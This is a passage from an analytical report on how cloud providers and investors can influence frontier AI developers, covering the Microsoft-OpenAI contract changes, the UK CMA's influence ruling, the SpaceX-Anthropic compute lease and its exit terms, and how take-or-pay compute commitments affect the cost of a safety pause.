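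Developers also help design the chips. Anthropic works with Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium, so those chips should suit its models unusually well. This makes the chips cheaper for Anthropic to use, but it also makes switching to other chips more expensive. Amazon doesn't supply the hardware to other companies' data centres, so Anthropic could not move a Trainium-based system to another cloud or to its own data centre. At least one provider in the study valued its partnership partly because it kept a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

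### How the Microsoft and OpenAI contract changed

Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment in OpenAI gave it broad commercial rights but little formal control. Besides being OpenAI's only cloud provider, Microsoft was at first solely responsible for turning the partnership's new technology into products, according to the CMA. But investors in OpenAI's profit-making subsidiary had no vote on management decisions, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft had a right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, but Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that it had not used this right. Microsoft never did use it, and the 2023 agreement did not include it.

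The 2021 agreement gave OpenAI some freedom to sell its technology itself. The next agreement came with the $10 billion investment of January 2023. It was to run for about eight years and required OpenAI to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft would build. OpenAI's demand for compute grew so fast that the two companies later had to sign further agreements.

One term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft strongly favoured OpenAI. Microsoft's licence did not cover *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, and OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. On paper, OpenAI could therefore withhold its most advanced systems from its largest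 investor. If Microsoft had disputed the declaration, the two companies would probably have ended up in court.

The companies have since renegotiated the contract three times. The table gives the main terms Microsoft announced in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained or kept |
|---|---|---|
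| January 2025 | May buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft does not supply it; may build more, mainly for research and training | A large new Azure commitment; OpenAI's API stays on Azure |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's support for its restructuring; no more right of first refusal; may develop some products with other companies | About 27% of the new company; $250 billion of extra Azure purchases; rights to models until 2032, even after AGI; freedom to pursue AGI itself |
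| April 2026 | May sell all its products on any cloud; a ceiling on its revenue share payments | Stops paying OpenAI a revenue share; receives OpenAI's until 2030, whatever its technology achieves; new products normally come to Azure first |

The January 2025 changes let OpenAI announce Stargate on the same day, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that proposed to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres for OpenAI. The CMA noted that the new freedom had important limits. For instance, OpenAI could not use compute from any provider other than Microsoft for its API.

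By September OpenAI had listed Google as a cloud partner and reportedly planned to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, according to *OpenAI gets the green light to see other clouds* (Carroll, 2025). A right of first refusal is worth little to a provider that can't build fast enough to use it, so the right Microsoft gave up in October had probably already lost part of its value. The $250 billion in Azure purchases was only partly the price of OpenAI's freedom, because the money would also buy compute that OpenAI expected to need.

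The other October terms were also costly for OpenAI. They left Microsoft with a stake worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had committed by 2023, and removed the cap on its returns. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft now owned more of OpenAI than the nonprofit that controls it does.

OpenAI also gave up most of the power it had from the AGI clause. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products afterwards, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. In April 2026 OpenAI agreed to keep paying the revenue share even if it reached AGI. GeekWire reported that the companies had removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models.

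Under the October agreement, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, and research included models meant only for internal use. OpenAI therefore might not have been able to keep such a model from Microsoft, even if it withheld the model from the public. The announcement did not explain what Microsoft could do with such a model.

OpenAI later announced a partnership with Amazon, which led to a dispute. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft said that its licence was still exclusive and that it would still host all "stateless" API requests, which a model answers without keeping a record of earlier ones. It added that its share of OpenAI's revenue had always included money from OpenAI's deals with competing cloud providers.

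The April 2026 agreement, announced as the Musk trial opened, ended that exclusivity, and Amazon soon offered OpenAI's models on its own cloud. OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon and Google (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), so Microsoft was partly accepting what had already happened. The share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft stayed at 20% (*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*). The companies did not announce the ceiling on these payments, but the news aggregator Particle News put it at $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that ceiling after $190 billion of sales, and further sales would earn Microsoft nothing more from the revenue share.

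At every step, OpenAI gained more freedom over its suppliers and sales channels in exchange for purchase commitments, shares and longer rights to its technology. It could offer these because investors and other cloud companies were competing to work with it. A developer that attracted less interest might have had to keep the original terms.

### Approval rights and the requests nobody refused

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. These rights varied considerably in how often providers used them and how much they could affect a developer's daily work. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in December 2023 and gave it up in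 July 2024. One person had also sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

Microsoft's strongest right concerned OpenAI's largest decisions. Michael Wetter, the Microsoft executive who testified about its revenue from OpenAI, acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's profit-making arm and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions. He added that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. Musk's lawyers argued that such influence amounted to control. Nadella also confirmed that Microsoft had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it could sell the technology.

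Some evidence suggests that Microsoft's approval right was an ordinary investor's protection that it never needed to use. The CMA found that most of Microsoft's vetoes were of a kind that financial investors typically have. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's business customers, and added features for Google Drive. When Apple wanted to build ChatGPT into its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal. In these cases OpenAI acted independently, but it may not have needed formal approval for any of them, so they are weak evidence about how the approval right worked.

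A record without refusals could also mean that OpenAI asked only for what it expected to get. If its managers raised plans with Microsoft informally and dropped any that Microsoft disliked, Microsoft would have no formal requests to reject. The CMA described a case that may have gone this way. Early in 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product using OpenAI's ordinary API instead. In the second half of 2024 OpenAI decided against another plan, which the CMA blacked out. Readers of the public decision can't tell whether Microsoft's attitude was the reason in either case.

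Microsoft could also approve a request in exchange for something. In its January 2025 announcement, Microsoft said it "has approved" OpenAI's plan to build more capacity, and in the same paragraph reported that OpenAI had made a large new Azure commitment. A few months earlier, OpenAI had complained to the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to increase its influence. OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft at the time and had good reason to complain, but the CMA concluded that the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence. Microsoft supported the restructuring a year later, in the agreement that gave it 27% of the company.

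Wetter's testimony may be accurate and still reveal little about Microsoft's power. It is hard to believe that Microsoft's right to say no had no effect on the restructuring. Even a company that intends to approve a change can use such a right to win concessions if the other side needs its approval badly enough. For smaller decisions, too much of the evidence is missing to tell whether the right mattered.

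### Money that depended on OpenAI's conversion

The pressure behind OpenAI's 2022 revenue target was informal, but later investors put their conditions in writing. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. According to the CMA, OpenAI issued them convertible interests, claims that can later become ordinary shares. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years, according to press reports at the time.

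SoftBank set a stricter deadline in the spring of 2025. It led a funding round of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI could therefore have lost $20 billion in funding by missing the date, whatever its directors thought of restructuring. It completed the restructuring in October.

These conditions probably strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position as well, because OpenAI needed its support to restructure before the deadline. If failing to reach an agreement would have cost OpenAI $20 billion, Microsoft could ask for concessions worth much of that sum and OpenAI would still have been better off accepting. The October terms are consistent with this account, but also with an ordinary trade in which each side gave up rights that the other valued more. No public document shows which explanation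 is correct.

It is harder to tell how much the investors changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI itself wanted to restructure so it could raise money on more conventional terms, and it needed approval from California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept control in the end. The investors' deadlines may have affected the timing of the conversion more than the resulting structure.

A sought-after developer can also impose conditions on its investors. Musk's xAI claimed that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors. The judge found that xAI had offered only news articles, which were hearsay, and could not produce any investor to confirm the claim, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

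### Influence and control in the UK decision

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after Microsoft supported Altman's return to OpenAI. British merger law recognises three levels of control. *Material influence* is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing some proposals. *De facto control* is the ability to determine that policy without owning a majority of the votes. A *controlling interest* gives full legal control. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger, which the CMA may review.

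Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to exert material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it was too late for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review that. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. On 5 March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not, though it found "a high degree of material influence". Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims, but OpenAI still found new investors, obtained compute elsewhere and made deals that did not suit Microsoft.

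Microsoft loosened its exclusivity only six weeks before the decision, and the CMA relied particularly on that change. The CMA did not rule on whether the earlier arrangement had amounted to control. Microsoft had a reason of its own to loosen the terms, because it was short of capacity, but it also knew that a regulator was examining OpenAI's dependence.

OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to build and how to split its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it submitted that Microsoft had some kind of hold over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. Each account suited OpenAI at the time, because it was first defending the partnership against a regulator and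 later seeking better terms from Microsoft.

The difference between influence and control also matters for safety. A backer with de facto control could order a developer to release a model. A backer with material influence can block a merger, withhold a permission or make a delay expensive, but the developer still decides and can refuse if it is willing to accept the consequences. The CMA did not investigate whether Microsoft had ever influenced a safety decision. It also stressed that its ruling on control did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

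## Ending or cutting back a developer's compute

A backer that can't give a developer orders may still be able to take away its compute. In May 2026 Anthropic leased a whole data centre from SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote soon afterwards that SpaceX could take back the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Suppliers rarely say such things in public. Most ways of reducing a developer's compute are less visible, and some are hard to distinguish from an unintended shortage.

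### How supply can shrink

The most direct method is to end the contract. SpaceX and Anthropic can each do so on 90 days' notice, once an initial period has passed. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic's managers would have to start looking for other chips that day, and its customers would be affected about three months later. When Anthropic gained the SpaceX machines, it immediately let customers use more of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Losing the machines would probably bring back the tighter limits, which customers would notice at once, though they might not learn the reason.

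Letting a contract expire has the same result, but the developer knows the date well in advance and the provider breaks no promise. To outsiders it looks like ordinary business. Musk wrote that SpaceX might renew Anthropic's lease at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. A developer that wants good renewal terms has a reason to keep its provider happy during the current contract.

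Slow delivery is harder to recognise as pressure, because new capacity needs chips, power and permits, and any of these can be late for innocent reasons. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, the larger of SpaceX's two Memphis data centres, because SpaceX allegedly lacked permits to run them, according to a Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. Such an order could have reduced Anthropic's supply even if SpaceX wanted to maintain it. A provider that wanted to punish a developer could blame similar problems, like the printer in Klein and colleagues' example who invents breakdowns.

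Late chips usually harm a developer over months, by postponing a training run or limiting how many new customers it can serve. Google, which also rents chips from SpaceX, negotiated some protection against delays. If SpaceX missed a delivery date in September, Google could cancel after a one-month grace period or take fewer chips for a lower fee, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, in Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter on company filings. Either option would save Google money but would not supply the missing chips.

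A provider that trains its own models can also give its own teams compute first. If the contract reserves particular machines for the developer, the provider can't quietly reassign them to its own researchers, but it may still decide who gets the next batch. Few people outside the provider would know how it decided, and the developer might notice only that its requests for more took longer. SpaceX has recently done roughly the opposite. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk has sidelined projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine and warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, because Anthropic and Google pay billions to rent that capacity.

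Finally, a provider can suspend a customer for breaking its usage rules. This may be the fastest method if the contract lets the provider skip the usual notice. The provider would presumably tell the developer which rule it broke, and either side could make the dispute public. Much depends on how the contract defines misuse and who decides whether it has happened.

### Musk's condition

Anthropic took all the capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis data centre, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. SpaceX had built it to train Grok, its own AI model, but had since moved that work to Colossus 2. Grok had too few users to take up the freed capacity. Axios cited a report that Musk's AI business was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though it was unclear how much of the low usage was due to weak demand.

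In February Musk called Anthropic "evil", but in May he wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took the right steps, but could "reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called the condition "a new form of supply chain risk".

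Such a condition could be a useful last resort if a model were helping people build weapons and its developer refused to act, because the supplier could switch off the machines. But Musk did not define harm, and he owns a competing model. He had also changed his mind about Anthropic within three months. Gene Munster, an investor, put the chance that the deal would still exist in two years at 80% and thought the main risk was Musk himself. "It's less about the actual provision; it's more just about who's running the provision," he told Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*.

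It isn't clear that the harm clause exists. Roytburg found no mention of it in the press release and could not establish whether it was in the contract. The descriptions of the lease in SpaceX's prospectus and Anthropic's S-1, as quoted by analysts, don't mention it either. According to them, the lease can be ended with 90 days' notice and without a reason. SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves, so the clause could still be in the contract or in a usage policy attached to it.

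Such a clause would add little once SpaceX could give notice, because SpaceX could then end the agreement for any reason, stated or not. The clause would matter if it let SpaceX stop supplying compute during the initial period or with less than 90 days' notice.

### What the two companies filed

SpaceX first disclosed the price and length of the lease on 20 May, in the filing for its share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the machines online, and either side could end the lease on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for the full three years.

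Eight days later, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He said the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote. He promised not to cut Anthropic off abruptly, but added that SpaceX might want the machines back if compute became very scarce. Reuters noted that the filing had not mentioned a six-month lease. The difference mattered to potential SpaceX investors, since six months at the full rate would bring in $7.5 billion instead of $45 billion. It also mattered to Anthropic, because Musk had now given a second reason for taking the compute back, one that didn't depend on Anthropic's conduct.

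In June SpaceX amended its prospectus to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which matches Musk's account if his 180 days included the notice period. If notice could begin only after the 180 days, as he seemed to say, the lease would have lasted at least 270 days.

By October the companies had changed the terms again. Anthropic disclosed the new terms in its S-1, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them with those in the June prospectus.

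| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Musk on X, May | Anthropic's S-1, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $1.25 billion | No figure in these posts | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion at the full rate | No figure in these posts | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Planned end | May 2029 | No commitment "for years" | Some time in 2029 |
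| Earliest exit | About early November 2026 | After 180 or 270 days, depending on the reading | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other |
| Reason needed | None given | Harm to humanity, or a shortage of compute | None given |

IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) pointed out that the $120.5 billion is a maximum, which the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions. The earliest exit date matters more for leverage. According to Anthropic's S-1, the initial periods end in January and March 2027, and either side may cancel on 90 days' notice after that. Until then, neither can threaten to give notice to get an immediate concession. But the monthly rent is about two and a half times what it was in June, so an exit in the spring would harm both much more.

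Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and $5.0 billion of its compute in the quarter was under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic did not name the supplier. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that SpaceX received about the same amount, roughly a third of its revenue, from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If the two sums are the same money, SpaceX accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's compute spending but a smaller share of the actual computing, because short-term compute, Anthropic says, costs significantly more than compute bought under long contracts.

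Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but some of that may not arrive in time. Of its future commitments, $213.8 billion can still be terminated or depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise money or find a building. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027, months after SpaceX could leave. It warns investors that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". It also has firmer contracts with Amazon, Google and others that will supply a good deal of compute in 2027, so losing SpaceX would not shut it down. But Anthropic would probably have to limit customers' use again or delay some training.

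### "Easily be redeployed"

The day after Musk described the lease as short, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements in full. A company generally has to file an ordinary business contract only if its business depends substantially on it. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that its business did not depend substantially on the agreements. They wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They added that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

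If that is right, SpaceX has good alternatives to the lease, and the same shortage leaves Anthropic with poor ones. SpaceX would lose little by ending the lease while Anthropic could lose a lot, so Anthropic would have to take seriously any threat to end it.

But the lawyers were arguing that SpaceX should not have to publish a contract, so they had a reason to make Anthropic sound easy to replace. A month earlier, Colossus 1 had been underused. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays sending data between Colossus 1 and its other data centres, and that their chips did not match. SpaceX might therefore struggle to use Colossus 1 for Grok, whatever it could do with the newer machines.

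SpaceX's better argument is that it has other customers. Google agreed to pay it about $920 million a month until June 2029, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), and the start-up Reflection AI also signed a deal. But Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month, more than three times as much as Google. SpaceX could look for new customers during the notice period, but if the machines then stood idle for three months, it would lose $9.3 billion in rent.

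The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said in November that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could use the exit clause to cancel, then offer Anthropic the same machines at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow the construction of data centres. The governor-elect of Texas, for instance, had called for a pause in approving new ones. Musk replied that the clause could also work against SpaceX, whose revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

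Palihapitiya's prices look too high. Doubling the October rate would bring the rent to $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue keeps growing by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did then, it will reach about $11 billion a month by the second quarter of 2027, and the doubled rent would take more than half of that. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a while, but it would have good reason to give up some of the machines, so a smaller increase would be easier to impose.

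SpaceX could use the same threat to back a demand about Anthropic's conduct. The terms the companies have described would not prevent this, because SpaceX needs no reason to give notice. In July Musk posted an assurance that he would not sabotage Anthropic, but neither that post nor his post about reclaiming the compute binds SpaceX.

### The news since November

Neither company had announced by early December 2026 that it was giving notice, and Cape Fear Advisors reads the S-1 as preventing either from doing so before January. Anthropic filed an updated prospectus on 10 November with the same $120.5 billion ceiling and the same monthly price, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

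Two days later, a report of a meeting between Anthropic's executives and stock analysts suggested that Anthropic might be the one to leave. The contracts would not run past the middle of 2027, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久 马斯克秒回* (2026). Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take back all the compute, but that he thought the opposite was more likely. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported that by 23 November he was suggesting Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts. That would be about six times the capacity SpaceX had running at the end of September.

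These remarks are weak evidence of what either company will do. With the first notice date two months away, each gains by appearing able to manage without the other. Anthropic also had to reassure investors that it could replace expensive short-term compute, and Musk's shareholders wanted to hear that demand was growing.

### No known case of a cut-off

No cloud provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer's compute to change its conduct. In November 2023 some people feared that OpenAI would lose access to Azure, but Microsoft did not end it. Microsoft had earlier refused to subsidise OpenAI's *Dota 2* project, mainly because of the cost.

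An open cut-off would be hard to hide, because customers would notice the missing service and somebody would probably talk. The lack of a known case is therefore fair evidence that providers haven't done this often, but the record is short. Microsoft has supplied OpenAI for about ten years, Amazon and Google have each supplied Anthropic for about three, and several other arrangements are much newer, for a total of roughly 20 years of supply. If providers cut off developers an average of once every ten years of supply, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no cut-offs in 20.

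The record reveals even less about the quieter methods. A provider that delivered chips late as a punishment would be hard to distinguish from one whose delivery was simply late, and a decision to favour its own researchers might never become public. A successful threat would not appear in the record as a cut-off, because the developer would have given in first. SpaceX, the supplier that has spoken most openly about taking compute back, has not yet reached the date when it can give notice.

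## Compute bills owed whether or not the capacity is used

Compute bills give a developer a constant incentive to keep growing, even if no one threatens it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft by 2036. These are *take-or-pay commitments*, which means Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

### Why a pause saves so little

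A developer that promises to buy $100 million of compute a year but uses only $60 million must still pay the other $40 million, which is called a *true-up*. Providers want such promises because they must build data centres, often with borrowed money, before they can earn anything from them. In return, the developer gets a lower price and a predictable supply.

The drawback is that a developer that slows down still owes the full bill. In an invented example, a developer takes in $120 million a quarter and uses $100 million of compute, half for training new models and half for serving customers. It finds something worrying in a safety test and stops training for a quarter, and its revenue falls by 30% to $84 million. If it rents machines by the hour, its compute bill falls to $50 million and its profit for the quarter rises from $20 million to $34 million. With a take-or-pay contract, it still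 owes $100 million and loses $16 million. The example ignores sales lost in later quarters, which would reduce profit under either contract.

The lost saving would be large for Anthropic. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, and much more on developing future models.

The same arithmetic applies to any decision that reduces revenue, such as banning a customer. Cape Fear Advisors noted Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Banning all of them would not have reduced the minimum payments, although Anthropic could probably have sold the capacity to somebody else while compute is scarce.

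### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic disclosed its minimum payments to the three cloud companies in its S-1 and updated them on 2 November. Sean (2026) worked out the yearly averages in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
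| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end any of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

The three minimums are less than a third of Anthropic's total commitments. In the same amendment, Anthropic put that total at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The other large items include the SpaceX deals and $161.2 billion of equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom. Eight days later Anthropic raised the total again, to $900.9 billion. It expects to incur about half of that before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between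 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Press reports gave smaller totals than $895.4 billion. Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so reporters calculated their own. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that suppliers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery and price. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* came out in September, before any of the filings were public. The $895.4 billion total is higher partly because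 it includes leases and deals signed after September.

If Anthropic stopped growing, it would still owe at least $276.2 billion and at most about $682 billion of the $895.4 billion. The lower figure is its minimum payments to the three clouds, and the upper figure excludes about $213.8 billion that is conditional or terminable. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed compute contracts, marks only $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable.

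### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, Kahn reports. That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate, while Anthropic's own commitments for the twelve months from October 2026 total $69.8 billion. The company is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts with fixed minimums.

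Anthropic needs to grow to pay these bills. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the compute payments alone. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it told investors in the S-1.

Anthropic's revenue may well cover its compute bill. Cape Fear Advisors projected that revenue over the next four quarters would be $193.6 billion if it keeps growing at its third-quarter rate, and $81.7 billion if growth continues to slow. The higher figure is almost three times the compute bill. The lower one would leave about $12 billion for salaries and everything else, which isn't enough at the current rate of spending. After reading the whole S-1, Williams (2026) similarly concluded in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the commitments are easy to meet if growth continues, but could become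 a struggle if demand for Claude Code and the other products is close to saturation.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has signed contracts worth $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire, compared with $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Both totals use the maximum amount where a contract has a ceiling. About three-quarters of OpenAI's total is with Oracle and Microsoft. The cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts are unknown, so it could have more or less freedom to leave than Anthropic.

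OpenAI is still adding to its compute commitments. In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply it with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). OpenAI also raised the compute target it gave investors from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, and it expected to burn through $278 billion of cash (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It will presumably have to raise much of that cash from investors. A developer in that position has to worry about how a pause would affect its next funding round as well as its sales.

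### A pause of one quarter

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it could still choose to stop. It might soon have a reason to, since it told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Suppose it releases no new models for three months but keeps selling its existing ones, and its revenue immediately falls 30% below the third-quarter level, to $11.9 billion. If the $69.8 billion falls due evenly over the year, the compute bill for the quarter is $17.5 billion, which exceeds revenue by $5.6 billion before other costs.

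Those other costs can be estimated from the third-quarter results. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, and compute cost $9.9 billion, so everything else cost about $7.7 billion. About $2.0 billion of that was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. If the remaining $5.7 billion stayed the same during the pause, the company would be short by $11.3 billion in total.

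It could pay that easily. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. In November it raised another $79.4 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). A one-quarter pause would use about 5% of the combined $211.3 billion.

The 30% is a guess, and probably a pessimistic one for a single quarter. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models fared poorly against OpenAI's in the third quarter, yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%. This is only a loose comparison, because Anthropic kept releasing models throughout.

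### A pause of two years

A longer pause is harder to estimate because the bills rise. By its latest figures, Anthropic expects these bills to total $451.6 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, with only $70.7 billion in the first year. The remaining $380.9 billion averages about $117.2 billion a year. The two-year cases below use that average for the second year and keep other costs at $5.7 billion a quarter. The average may be too high for the second year if the bills rise gradually. The cases differ only in revenue. In the milder case, revenue drops by 30% once and then holds steady, perhaps because rivals have paused too. In the other, rivals keep releasing better models and revenue falls by a further 30% every quarter.

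| Invented case, $ billion | Compute bill | Other costs | Revenue | Shortfall | Left from 211.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter, revenue down 30% | 17.5 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 200.0 |
| Two years, revenue down 30% and then steady | 187.9 | 45.6 | 95.2 | 138.3 | 73.0 |
| Two years, revenue down 30% every quarter | 187.9 | 45.6 | 37.4 | 196.1 | 15.2 |

In the last case, Anthropic would reach the end of the pause with $15.2 billion and a compute bill of about $29 billion for the next quarter. It would need a rescue at a time when it had very little revenue and an outdated model. If customers stayed, it would have enough money for roughly another three quarters and could use that time to release something new.

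Anthropic can afford a short pause on its own, so the compute bill is a poor excuse for refusing one. A two-year pause while competitors carry on might ruin it. At some point between those lengths, its managers would have to start choosing between continuing the pause and saving the company, and they would know this from the beginning.

The calculation leaves out new financing, some of which a pause would make harder to get. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but the money depends partly on revenue targets, and Zinner reports that Google can defer it if Anthropic misses them. A pause could therefore cut off this money just when Anthropic needed it. Broadcom's financing is more expensive. It lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of chip rent by issuing notes at 9% interest, which is added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn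 chip notes*). Anthropic could also sell more shares, though investors might not want them during a long pause. In *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, Ortutay (2026) expected the company to run through its cash quickly even without a pause, unless it raised more.

### Could Anthropic get out of the bills?

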